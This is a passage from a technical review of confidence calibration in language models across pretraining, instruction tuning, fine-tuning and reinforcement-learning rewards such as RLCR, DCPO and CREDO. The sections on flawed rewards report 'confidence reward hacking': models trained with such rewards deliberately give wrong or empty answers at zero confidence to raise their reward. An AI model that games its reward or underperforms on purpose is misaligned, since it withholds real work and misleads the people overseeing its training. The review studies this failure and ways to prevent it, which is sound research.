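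This describes only the best possible predictor, and no real model is that good, so it doesn't yet show that real models are calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses a weaker condition, assuming only that no simple correction to the model's outputs, such as turning every 0.7 into 0.6, would lower its loss by much. The paper proves that such a model is close to calibrated, and that a nearly calibrated model has little to gain from such corrections. A model can meet this condition without knowing much. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday can give each date a probability of about 1 in 365 and still be calibrated.

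Calibration does depend on when training stops. Image classifiers also train on proper losses, yet some are badly overconfident. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, attribute this to how developers decide when to stop. Developers of classifiers often continue training after the loss on new images has started to rise, because they care about the share of correct labels, while developers of language models watch the loss itself and stop before it rises.

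### From calibrated words to calibrated answers

Calibrated token probabilities are enough to give calibrated confidence in a multiple-choice answer, because the whole answer is one letter. But for an open question, the model divides its probability among wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Nakkiran and colleagues define confidence over meanings. They sample 50 answers to a question at temperature 1 and group those that mean the same thing, using a second language model when simple text matching isn't enough. The share of samples in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions where the share is 70%, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time.

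To see why pretraining might produce this, take all the questions on which a model has semantic confidence $c$. Multiply the probability of every wording of its most common answer by $e^t$, then rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1. For a small adjustment, the average loss changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{dt}\right|_{t=0} = c-\text{acc}(c),$$

where $\text{acc}(c)$ is how often the most common answer is right on those questions. If confidence is 0.7 and accuracy 0.6, the rate is 0.1, so a slightly negative $t$ would lower the loss. The rate is zero only when confidence equals accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result: a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

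The next step is to assume that pretraining already finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The available proofs cover only weaker versions of this claim.

Whether this adjustment is easy to learn depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely, it has to adjust the probability of each possible first token according to how likely that token is to lead to "Paris". To do this, it must estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it has written anything. Semantic calibration therefore requires that the model can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Researchers can check this condition without an answer key because it doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

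Three predictions follow:

- Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly, in a word or a sentence.
- Training on preferences or rewards can break calibration, because it does not use log loss. Supervised fine-tuning does use log loss, so calibration can survive it.
- A chain of thought can break calibration, because the model often can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem.

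Nakkiran and colleagues tested these in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two math datasets, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Every prompt included five worked examples.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, unlike in earlier multiple-choice tests, where calibration improved with size. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about math. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the samples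 gave a different answer.

They also tested the condition directly. For five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. The worse the add-on did, the larger the model's calibration error. This supports the theory, but the poor predictions came from the chain-of-thought cases and one very small model, so the 15 results mostly repeat the contrast between reasoning and answering directly.

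Base models look less well calibrated when confidence is measured in other ways. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested 16 pretrained models on facts about how things are related and found most of them overconfident. Models pretrained to fill in blanks were the most overconfident, but others were too. The best-calibrated confidence scores accounted for how much a model's judgment changed when a statement was rephrased, which fits the idea that calibration is better for meanings than for particular wordings. Even the largest models did not accurately represent what verbal expressions of confidence mean, so calibrated sampling does not imply that the confidence a model expresses in words is calibrated.

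### Matching the text without matching the truth

Log loss rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text. If 80% of the passages that answer a question repeat a popular misconception, the loss is lowest when the model gives the misconception a probability of 0.8. A base model can therefore be as confident in a common falsehood as in a well-known fact. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory does not cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the theory assumes that the right answers follow the same distribution as the training text.

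Calibration is also an average over many questions, so a model could be overconfident about medicine and underconfident about geography, yet look calibrated on a mixed test. Nakkiran and colleagues' result covers only the model's most common answer, not the probabilities of the alternatives.

### What instruction tuning does to confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made an early and influential comparison. It plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The base model was well calibrated, but calibration was noticeably worse after post-training. Capability hardly changed, with the average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams going from 73.7% to 74.0%.

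Newer open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The paper measured confidence using the probabilities the models assigned to the lettered options. It also tested each tuned model with and without the chat format, which marks who wrote each part of a conversation.

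| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no chat format | ECE, tuned with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

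Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. The tuning itself raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. The tuned models were also worse calibrated when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence using P(True), percentages or verbal labels. The increase in ECE ranged from a doubling in the larger Llama model to a sevenfold rise in the smaller Gemma.

These finished models had been through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't show which kind worsened their calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effects of two kinds by comparing three versions of one Mistral model: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. The theory predicts this result, though it comes from only one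 model family.

DPO trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. In the ideal case, it multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with how strongly people prefer it. This is the same kind of adjustment as the $e^t$ above, but people's preferences set its size rather than accuracy. Suppose people tend to prefer replies that give the model's most common answer, and $t$ is 1. Confidence of 0.7 in that answer would rise to 0.86, but the answer would still be right 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can distort confidence in a similar way.

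### Confidence in answers labeled as the model's own

The chat format also makes models more confident in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On MMLU, average confidence was higher when it appeared as the model's reply, by 0.16 with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.27 with verbal labels. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22. If the models had been agreeing with the user, they would have been more confident in the answers in the user's message.

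The researchers suggest that the model treats having produced an answer as evidence for it. But in the MMLU test they presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including options it would never have chosen. The bias therefore seems to depend more on an answer being labeled as the model's than on the model having worked it out. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

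The design also makes the effect on calibration look large. Three of the four options are wrong, so anything that raises confidence overall will increase the error. On open-ended versions of the same questions, presenting the answer as the model's own raised ECE by 0.06 to 0.18, compared with 0.10 to 0.26 in the multiple-choice test. The smaller increase is still enough to make the proposed remedy useful. It involves showing the model its answer as if the user had written it, then asking for its confidence, and requires no retraining.

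### Does supervised fine-tuning leave confidence intact?

In theory, calibration can survive supervised fine-tuning, but developers often train on a small dataset several times, and confidence can change during this training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined this for six models and three tasks: reading comprehension, math and English-to-Afrikaans translation. It computed 12 confidence scores from token probabilities, agreement among several outputs, or both, which gave 216 combinations of score, task and model.

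For each combination, the study discarded the least confident outputs first and tracked the average quality of the rest. A result of 1 means confidence ranked the outputs as well as their true quality would have, and 0 means it did no better than chance. This measures discrimination, although the study calls it calibration. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 combinations and better in 104. The change was statistically significant for 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements.

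Part of the near-even split is probably an artifact of how the study handled one of its 12 scores, average token entropy. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so high entropy means low confidence. Another score is average token probability, which is high when confidence is high. In all 18 pairs of model and task, the changes for these two scores are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, such as +0.626 and −0.638. We would expect this if the study had ranked outputs by entropy without reversing its direction, so that an improvement counted as a decline. For average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 pairs, including all six for reading comprehension, but got worse in four of the six for math.

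Some of the models were not yet attempting the task before fine-tuning, so their first scores meant little as a baseline. When the study instead compared each model after one pass through the data with its final version, 110 combinations got worse, but only two of those changes were significant.

Its more informative results are for individual outputs, where average token probability tended to rise with further training whether or not the output had improved. In one example, a model first answered correctly that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it denied this with a score of 0.70. Anyone who sets a confidence threshold before fine-tuning should therefore check it again afterwards.

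### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

Fine-tuning can also change which questions a model answers correctly. Researchers had long suspected that training a model to state facts it didn't already know would teach it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on a base version of Google's PaLM 2.

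They first sorted factual questions by how well the model could already answer them. They put each question in ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. A fact was "highly known" if the top answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, "weakly known" if it was never right but some of the sampled answers were, and "unknown" if none of the answers were right. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of these facts and tested it on other questions.

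The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Early in training, when it had learned few of them, they did little harm. The damage came later, as this table of accuracy at the best stopping point and after 50 passes through the data shows:

| Facts used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on all test questions | Accuracy on highly known test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
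| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the questions wrong that it had once answered reliably. Across all the mixtures, a simple linear formula fitted test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Accuracy is in percent, and $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model had learned, each as a share of the fine-tuning set. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

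They could limit the damage by stopping early or removing the unknown facts. They also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know", in a dataset that was half known and half unknown. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered every question and got 43.0% right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, so most but not all of the answers the model withheld would have been wrong.

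The study tested only one model and counted wrong answers without measuring confidence. Later work, including *Stick to What You Know* (2026), has repeated the main result. That paper also points to similar findings for long answers and for individual claims in instruction data. The cause is still disputed.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that fine-tuning encourages hallucinations mainly by making the model forget facts it knew. In their experiments on Qwen and Llama models, accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned new ones, and stayed level when the training data contained only known facts. To find the cause, they taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. With a million new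 facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were codes. With 10,000 facts and names that were partly code, the drop in accuracy grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented and the real places.

The proposed explanation is that similar names share storage, so learning "Bergadena is in Greece" also pushes the language model toward placing Milan in Greece. A mathematical model of this process predicts that a fact is easier to lose when the right answer has only a small lead over the alternatives, so the language model should first lose the facts it is least sure of.

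Kaplan and colleagues consider their result hard to reconcile with a learned habit of guessing, since the codes also trained the model to give answers it had no basis for. But a model might learn to guess only when a question contains a code, and a habit of guessing could also spread more easily between similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes separate evidence for habits from Kang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to respond to unfamiliar examples. That would explain why "I don't know" labels carry over to new questions. The two causes can operate together.

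Kaplan and colleagues largely prevented this forgetting by penalizing the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. When the new facts were unwanted, updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, had a similar benefit. Both methods also reduced forgetting on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset, where standard fine-tuning had lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak.

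## What does reinforcement learning do to confidence, and can a different reward repair it?

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that loss with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how confident the model was.

### Why a reward for correctness alone leads to overconfidence

Suppose a model gives each possible response $y$ to a question the probability $\pi(y)$, and $R(y)$ is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is

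$$J=\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y),$$

which is linear in the probabilities. Unlike log loss, $J$ does not favor probabilities that match the true frequencies. It keeps rising as probability moves from wrong responses to right ones, until the right ones have all of it.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the optimum puts all the probability on a single right response. But their detailed proof shows only that any division of the probability among right responses earns the maximum reward, so the model can collapse onto one of them but doesn't have to. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong* why training tends toward collapse anyway. Each update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, and after many updates even a slight advantage can push a response's probability close to 1.

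A probability near 1 is appropriate for a correct response to a training question. On new questions, though, a model's probabilities change gradually with the wording, while changing even one number in a math problem can change which answer is correct. The model may then be nearly certain of a wrong answer, and RLVR never penalizes that certainty, because a wrong answer earns 0 however confident the model is.

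Ma and colleagues observed the effect in Qwen3-8B, an open model that they trained on math with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This common form of RLVR samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model's mean confidence, measured from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also report that the part of ECE from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

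Total ECE fell over the same training, from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The figure of 0.362 is larger than total ECE, so it is presumably an average over only the answers in the overconfident bins. If so, confidence became more inflated in those bins while the average gap over all answers shrank.

Other experiments also found lower calibration error on the kind of task the model was trained on. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Xie and colleagues trained a model of the same size on seven tasks, including trivia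 and grade-school math.

| Experiment | Accuracy, before → after RLVR | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Damani and colleagues, six unfamiliar tests | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Wu and colleagues, BeyondAIME | 29.1% → 36.1% | 0.63 → 0.56 |
| Xie and colleagues, seven tasks | 78.2% → 80.6% | 0.16 → 0.14 |

Calibration error fell wherever accuracy rose noticeably, as we would expect if the models stayed overconfident but got more answers right. On the unfamiliar tests, accuracy barely changed and the error grew. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, however, the error on unfamiliar tests rose only from 0.28 to 0.29. The Qwen3 models had already been through reinforcement learning before these experiments, so their "before" figures are not those of a base model.

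The clearer damage is to discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. After RLVR, Damani and colleagues' model put nearly all its stated confidence values above 0.9, and its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.50, no better than chance. The same high confidence looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, because the model happened to get about 90% of the questions right. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens still had an AUROC of 0.72, so the model had useful information about its answers, and the failure was largely in the confidence it stated.

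### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives its answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary reward for correctness and the second subtracts the Brier score. At confidence 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At confidence 0.1, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01.

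Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right. The expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the best confidence to state is $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. When the stated confidence equals $p$, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, one with a 50% chance earns 0.25, and one that is certain to be wrong earns 0.

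Adding a calibration term to the reward could weaken the incentive to answer correctly. If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating confidence 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to output empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Log loss fails even with the reward for correctness added. An honest model then expects

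$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is −0.19 at $p=0.5$. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0, which is more. An honest attempt becomes the better choice only when the chance of being right exceeds about 65%. The table gives the expected reward for an honest model under several schemes, the last of which counts the Brier score twice.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier score alone | Correctness and log loss | Correctness and double Brier score |
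|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.56 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Damani and colleagues built a guessing game to see whether a model would exploit this. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also output −1, which was never right. With log loss, it answered −1 with confidence 0 nearly every time, which gave it 0% accuracy and a perfect ECE of 0. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02.

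The main experiment used 20,000 HotpotQA questions for training, with none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer removed so that the model would meet questions it could not reliably answer. It compared RLCR with plain RLVR and with RLVR plus a second model of the same size, trained to judge whether the first model's answers were right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar tests, accuracy | Unfamiliar tests, ECE | Unfamiliar tests, AUROC |
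|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the six unfamiliar tests, which covered trivia, math, science and common sense, it cut ECE from 0.46 to 0.21. That is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still poor calibration. When the model gave different answers to the same unfamiliar question in separate attempts, its confidence in those answers often added up to more than 1, although at most one could be right.

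The reward accounts for more of the improvement in calibration than the written analysis does. When Damani and colleagues prompted a plain RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.34. An RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an ECE of 0.09 and used fewer than half as many tokens as it did with the analysis.

### When wrong answers earn more than right ones

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can exploit such rewards. The model learns to answer wrongly, or to decline to answer, because it can then be rewarded for accurately stating a low confidence. The paper calls this "confidence reward hacking" and works out which rewards prevent it.

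Suppose a right answer given with confidence $q$ earns $f(q)$ and a wrong one earns $g(q)$. The scheme must make honesty optimal, which is the usual condition for a proper scoring rule. An honest model's expected reward must also never fall as its chance $p$ of being right increases. The slope of that expected reward is $f(p)-g(p)$, so the second condition holds exactly when a wrong answer never earns more than a right one given with the same confidence. RLCR meets it because the difference is $2q$, which is never negative. If the Brier score counts double, the difference is $4q-1$, which is negative below a confidence of 0.25. At confidence 0.1, for example, a right answer earns −0.62 and a wrong one −0.02.

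Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards. The results below come from HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, which makes some questions much harder than others.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
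| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double Brier score, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as if the model were selecting questions to answer wrongly. For example, it answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Log loss reduced accuracy more, which fits its higher break-even point of 65%, compared with 50% for the double Brier score.

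The effect of a flawed reward also depends on the data. On DeepMath, a set of hard math problems, both flawed rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. On an easier math set, the double Brier score did no visible harm. Damani and colleagues had also found no collapse when they used log loss on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. A developer could therefore test a flawed reward on one dataset, find no problem, and then see accuracy collapse on another.

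Giving log loss less weight makes it safer. With a weight of about 0.19, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward than an honest attempt only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%. Tan and colleagues found that training with this weight gave accuracy comparable to that of training for correctness alone.

They also compared rewards that all make honesty optimal, some of which penalize overconfidence more heavily and others underconfidence. The trained models mostly leaned toward whichever error their reward penalized less. A proper scoring rule guarantees that honesty is optimal, but training stops short of the optimum, and the shape of the reward away from that point affects where the model ends up.

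### The same reward from abstention thresholds

Wu and colleagues also arrived at RLCR's reward, but they started from Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state a confidence threshold in the question and penalize wrong answers according to it. They first used this scheme as the training reward, with a random threshold $t$ in each prompt and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer.

It didn't work. The model learned to abstain more, but barely adjusted to the threshold. It abstained too often even at $t=0$, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and was still overconfident at $t=1$.

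Their second method removes the threshold from the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence $q$, and the training procedure works out what the reward would have been at every threshold if the model had answered when $q\ge t$ and abstained otherwise. To keep the penalties finite, Wu and colleagues rescale the rewards to 1 for a right answer, $2t-1$ for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

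$$\int_0^q 1\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=2q-q^2$$

for a right answer and

$$\int_0^q(-1)\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=-q^2$$

for a wrong one. These are exactly RLCR's rewards, since $1-(1-q)^2=2q-q^2$. Training with RLCR is thus the same as training for a user whose tolerance for error is unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer who expected mostly cautious users could give high thresholds more weight and get a different proper reward.

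On BeyondAIME, the 4-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.18 after this training, compared with 0.56 after plain reinforcement learning. Its AUROC was 0.90 and GPT-5's was 0.71, though GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems and the small model solved 40%. GPT-5 had no special training for this test, so the comparison shows how much such training can add, not that small models are naturally better at judging their answers.

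Wu and colleagues then tested the model on the factual questions of SimpleQA without further training. The AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.56 for the original model, so some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones carried over from math. But the calibration error was still 0.46. The model got only 6% of the questions right, so its stated confidence averaged roughly one half. These results support a more modest claim than the paper's description of calibration as a transferable "meta-skill".

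The same study also estimated confidence without having the model state a number. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm it used for most of its training, includes a second network called the critic, which learns to predict the reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's prediction at the end of a response estimates the chance that the answer is right. On BeyondAIME the critic had the lowest calibration error of all, 0.06, but on SimpleQA its error was 0.67, worse than that of stated confidence.

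### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

In theory, RLCR doesn't sacrifice accuracy, because the answer most likely to be right also earns the highest expected reward. But Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. They define a model's confidence on a question as the average over its possible responses. They assume that the model is overconfident, so this average exceeds its accuracy, and that its right responses carry higher confidence than its wrong ones. Training for accuracy then raises average confidence by shifting probability toward the right responses, while training for calibration should lower it.

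In symbols, let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence that goes with response $y$, and let $\ell$ be a calibration loss that increases with average confidence $C$ whenever the model is overconfident. Ma and colleagues show that

$$\langle\nabla J_{\text{acc}},\nabla J_{\text{cal}}\rangle=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi),$$

where the left side measures how far the directions of improvement for accuracy and calibration agree. Under the two assumptions both factors on the right are positive, so the result is negative and the directions conflict.

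The proof also treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, although accuracy changes during training too. The paper does not list this among its assumptions. For example, a model might answer a question correctly half the time, with confidence 0.9 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.8, which is 0.3 too high. If training raises its accuracy to 60%, its average confidence rises to 0.82. The gap grows to 0.32 when measured against the old accuracy, which is the conflict in the proof, but shrinks to 0.22 when measured against the new accuracy.

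RLCR also differs slightly from the method in the proof, because it compares each response's confidence with that response's own grade. If a model always states a confidence of 0.9, the Brier term subtracts 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so it favors right answers, as the correctness term does. The two terms conflict only when confidence is below 0.5, where the Brier term favors wrong answers.

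Ma and colleagues built Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) on this proof, but the method can be judged by its results regardless of the proof's merits. DCPO gives the reasoning and answer tokens the ordinary reward for correctness, and only the confidence tokens a reward for calibration. The target for confidence is the average of the individual answer's grade and the accuracy across all eight sampled answers. The group accuracy varies less by chance than a single grade does. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) later retested both methods in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, with three training runs each. The table shows accuracy followed by the ECE of stated confidence, all for Qwen3-8B.

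| Test | Plain RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, five math tests | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | 60.8%, 0.13 |
| Fan and colleagues, math | 70.6%, 0.20 | 68.2%, 0.16 | 72.2%, 0.22 |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | 58.1%, 0.18 | 55.3%, 0.08 | 57.6%, 0.15 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 62.7%, 0.36 | 61.8%, 0.23 | not tested |

In Ma and colleagues' own comparison, DCPO did better than RLCR on both counts. They report that RLCR lost about four points of accuracy, but that is relative to DCPO or to a plain RLVR model that did not have to state its confidence. When the plain model also had to state its confidence, its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4%, only about one point above RLCR's.

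Fan and colleagues' retest had more mixed results. RLCR was two to three points less accurate than plain RLVR, while DCPO lost little or no accuracy, but RLCR was better calibrated than DCPO. When Wu and colleagues tested models on three sets of competition problems, the one trained with RLCR's reward was slightly more accurate than the one trained with plain reinforcement learning. RLCR therefore probably lowers accuracy by zero to three points on most tasks.

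RLCR may reduce accuracy more on hard problems. In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR beat the plain model on the three easier sets when both had to state their confidence, but on two sets from the AIME, a difficult competition, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8% and from 28.3% to 24.1%. A year's AIME set has only 30 problems, so luck may explain part of the drop, but RLCR's reward also gives a reason to expect one. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, which is 1.8 at confidence 0.9 but only 0.2 at confidence 0.1. A model that honestly reports low confidence on hard problems therefore gets little extra reward for solving one. Standard GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which should offset some of this effect, but Damani and colleagues removed part of that rescaling.

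Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's reward for confidence, which uses the absolute difference from the target, is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose that 70% of a group's answers are right and the model can't tell which. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 but only 0.15 for stating 0.85, so the model does better by overstating its confidence. This could be why DCPO was less well calibrated than RLCR in the retest.

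Training confidence separately is not enough, either. Damani and colleagues took a finished RLVR model and trained only its analysis and confidence tokens, using the Brier score. Its accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other, or that a finished RLVR model may be a poor starting point.

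### Reading confidence from the model's output probabilities

RLCR and DCPO both have the model write its confidence as a number, which Fan and colleagues argue makes learning needlessly hard. The model samples the number at random, so the same answer may get 0.9 in one attempt and 0.7 in the next. Under a squared loss, the variance of these numbers adds directly to the expected penalty. Training also uses only the number the model wrote and the reward it received, not how a slightly different number would have changed the loss. In practice, the models settled on a few values and gave them to right and wrong answers alike.

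Their alternative, CREDO, reserves two tokens, $H$ for high and $L$ for low. After the answer and a short analysis, the training program reads the probabilities of these tokens and computes

$$q=\frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H)+\pi(L)}.$$

Computing $q$ involves no random sampling, and $q$ can take any value between 0 and 1. Because $q$ is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, training can lower its squared error directly, as in pretraining, while reinforcement learning continues to improve the answers.

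When Fan and colleagues kept only the most confident half of each method's math answers, 98.6% of CREDO's were right, compared with 95.2% for RLCR and 92.7% for plain RLVR. CREDO's confidence scores also allowed 372 distinct thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR. When they tested the models trained on programming on math, CREDO's ECE was 0.12 and RLCR's was 0.17.

Some of this comes from how CREDO trains, because it learns more from answers whose grade differs sharply from the model's confidence. Without that feature, its accuracy on math fell from 75.3% to 72.1% in one training run. To test the readout separately, Fan and colleagues took the older methods and replaced the number the model wrote with the average of the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For plain RLVR on math, this raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 but left ECE almost unchanged at 0.19. The model's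 output probabilities ranked its answers better than its written numbers did, but getting the values right took training. CREDO's drawback is that ordinary users don't see these probabilities unless the software displays them.

### Repairing confidence after reinforcement learning

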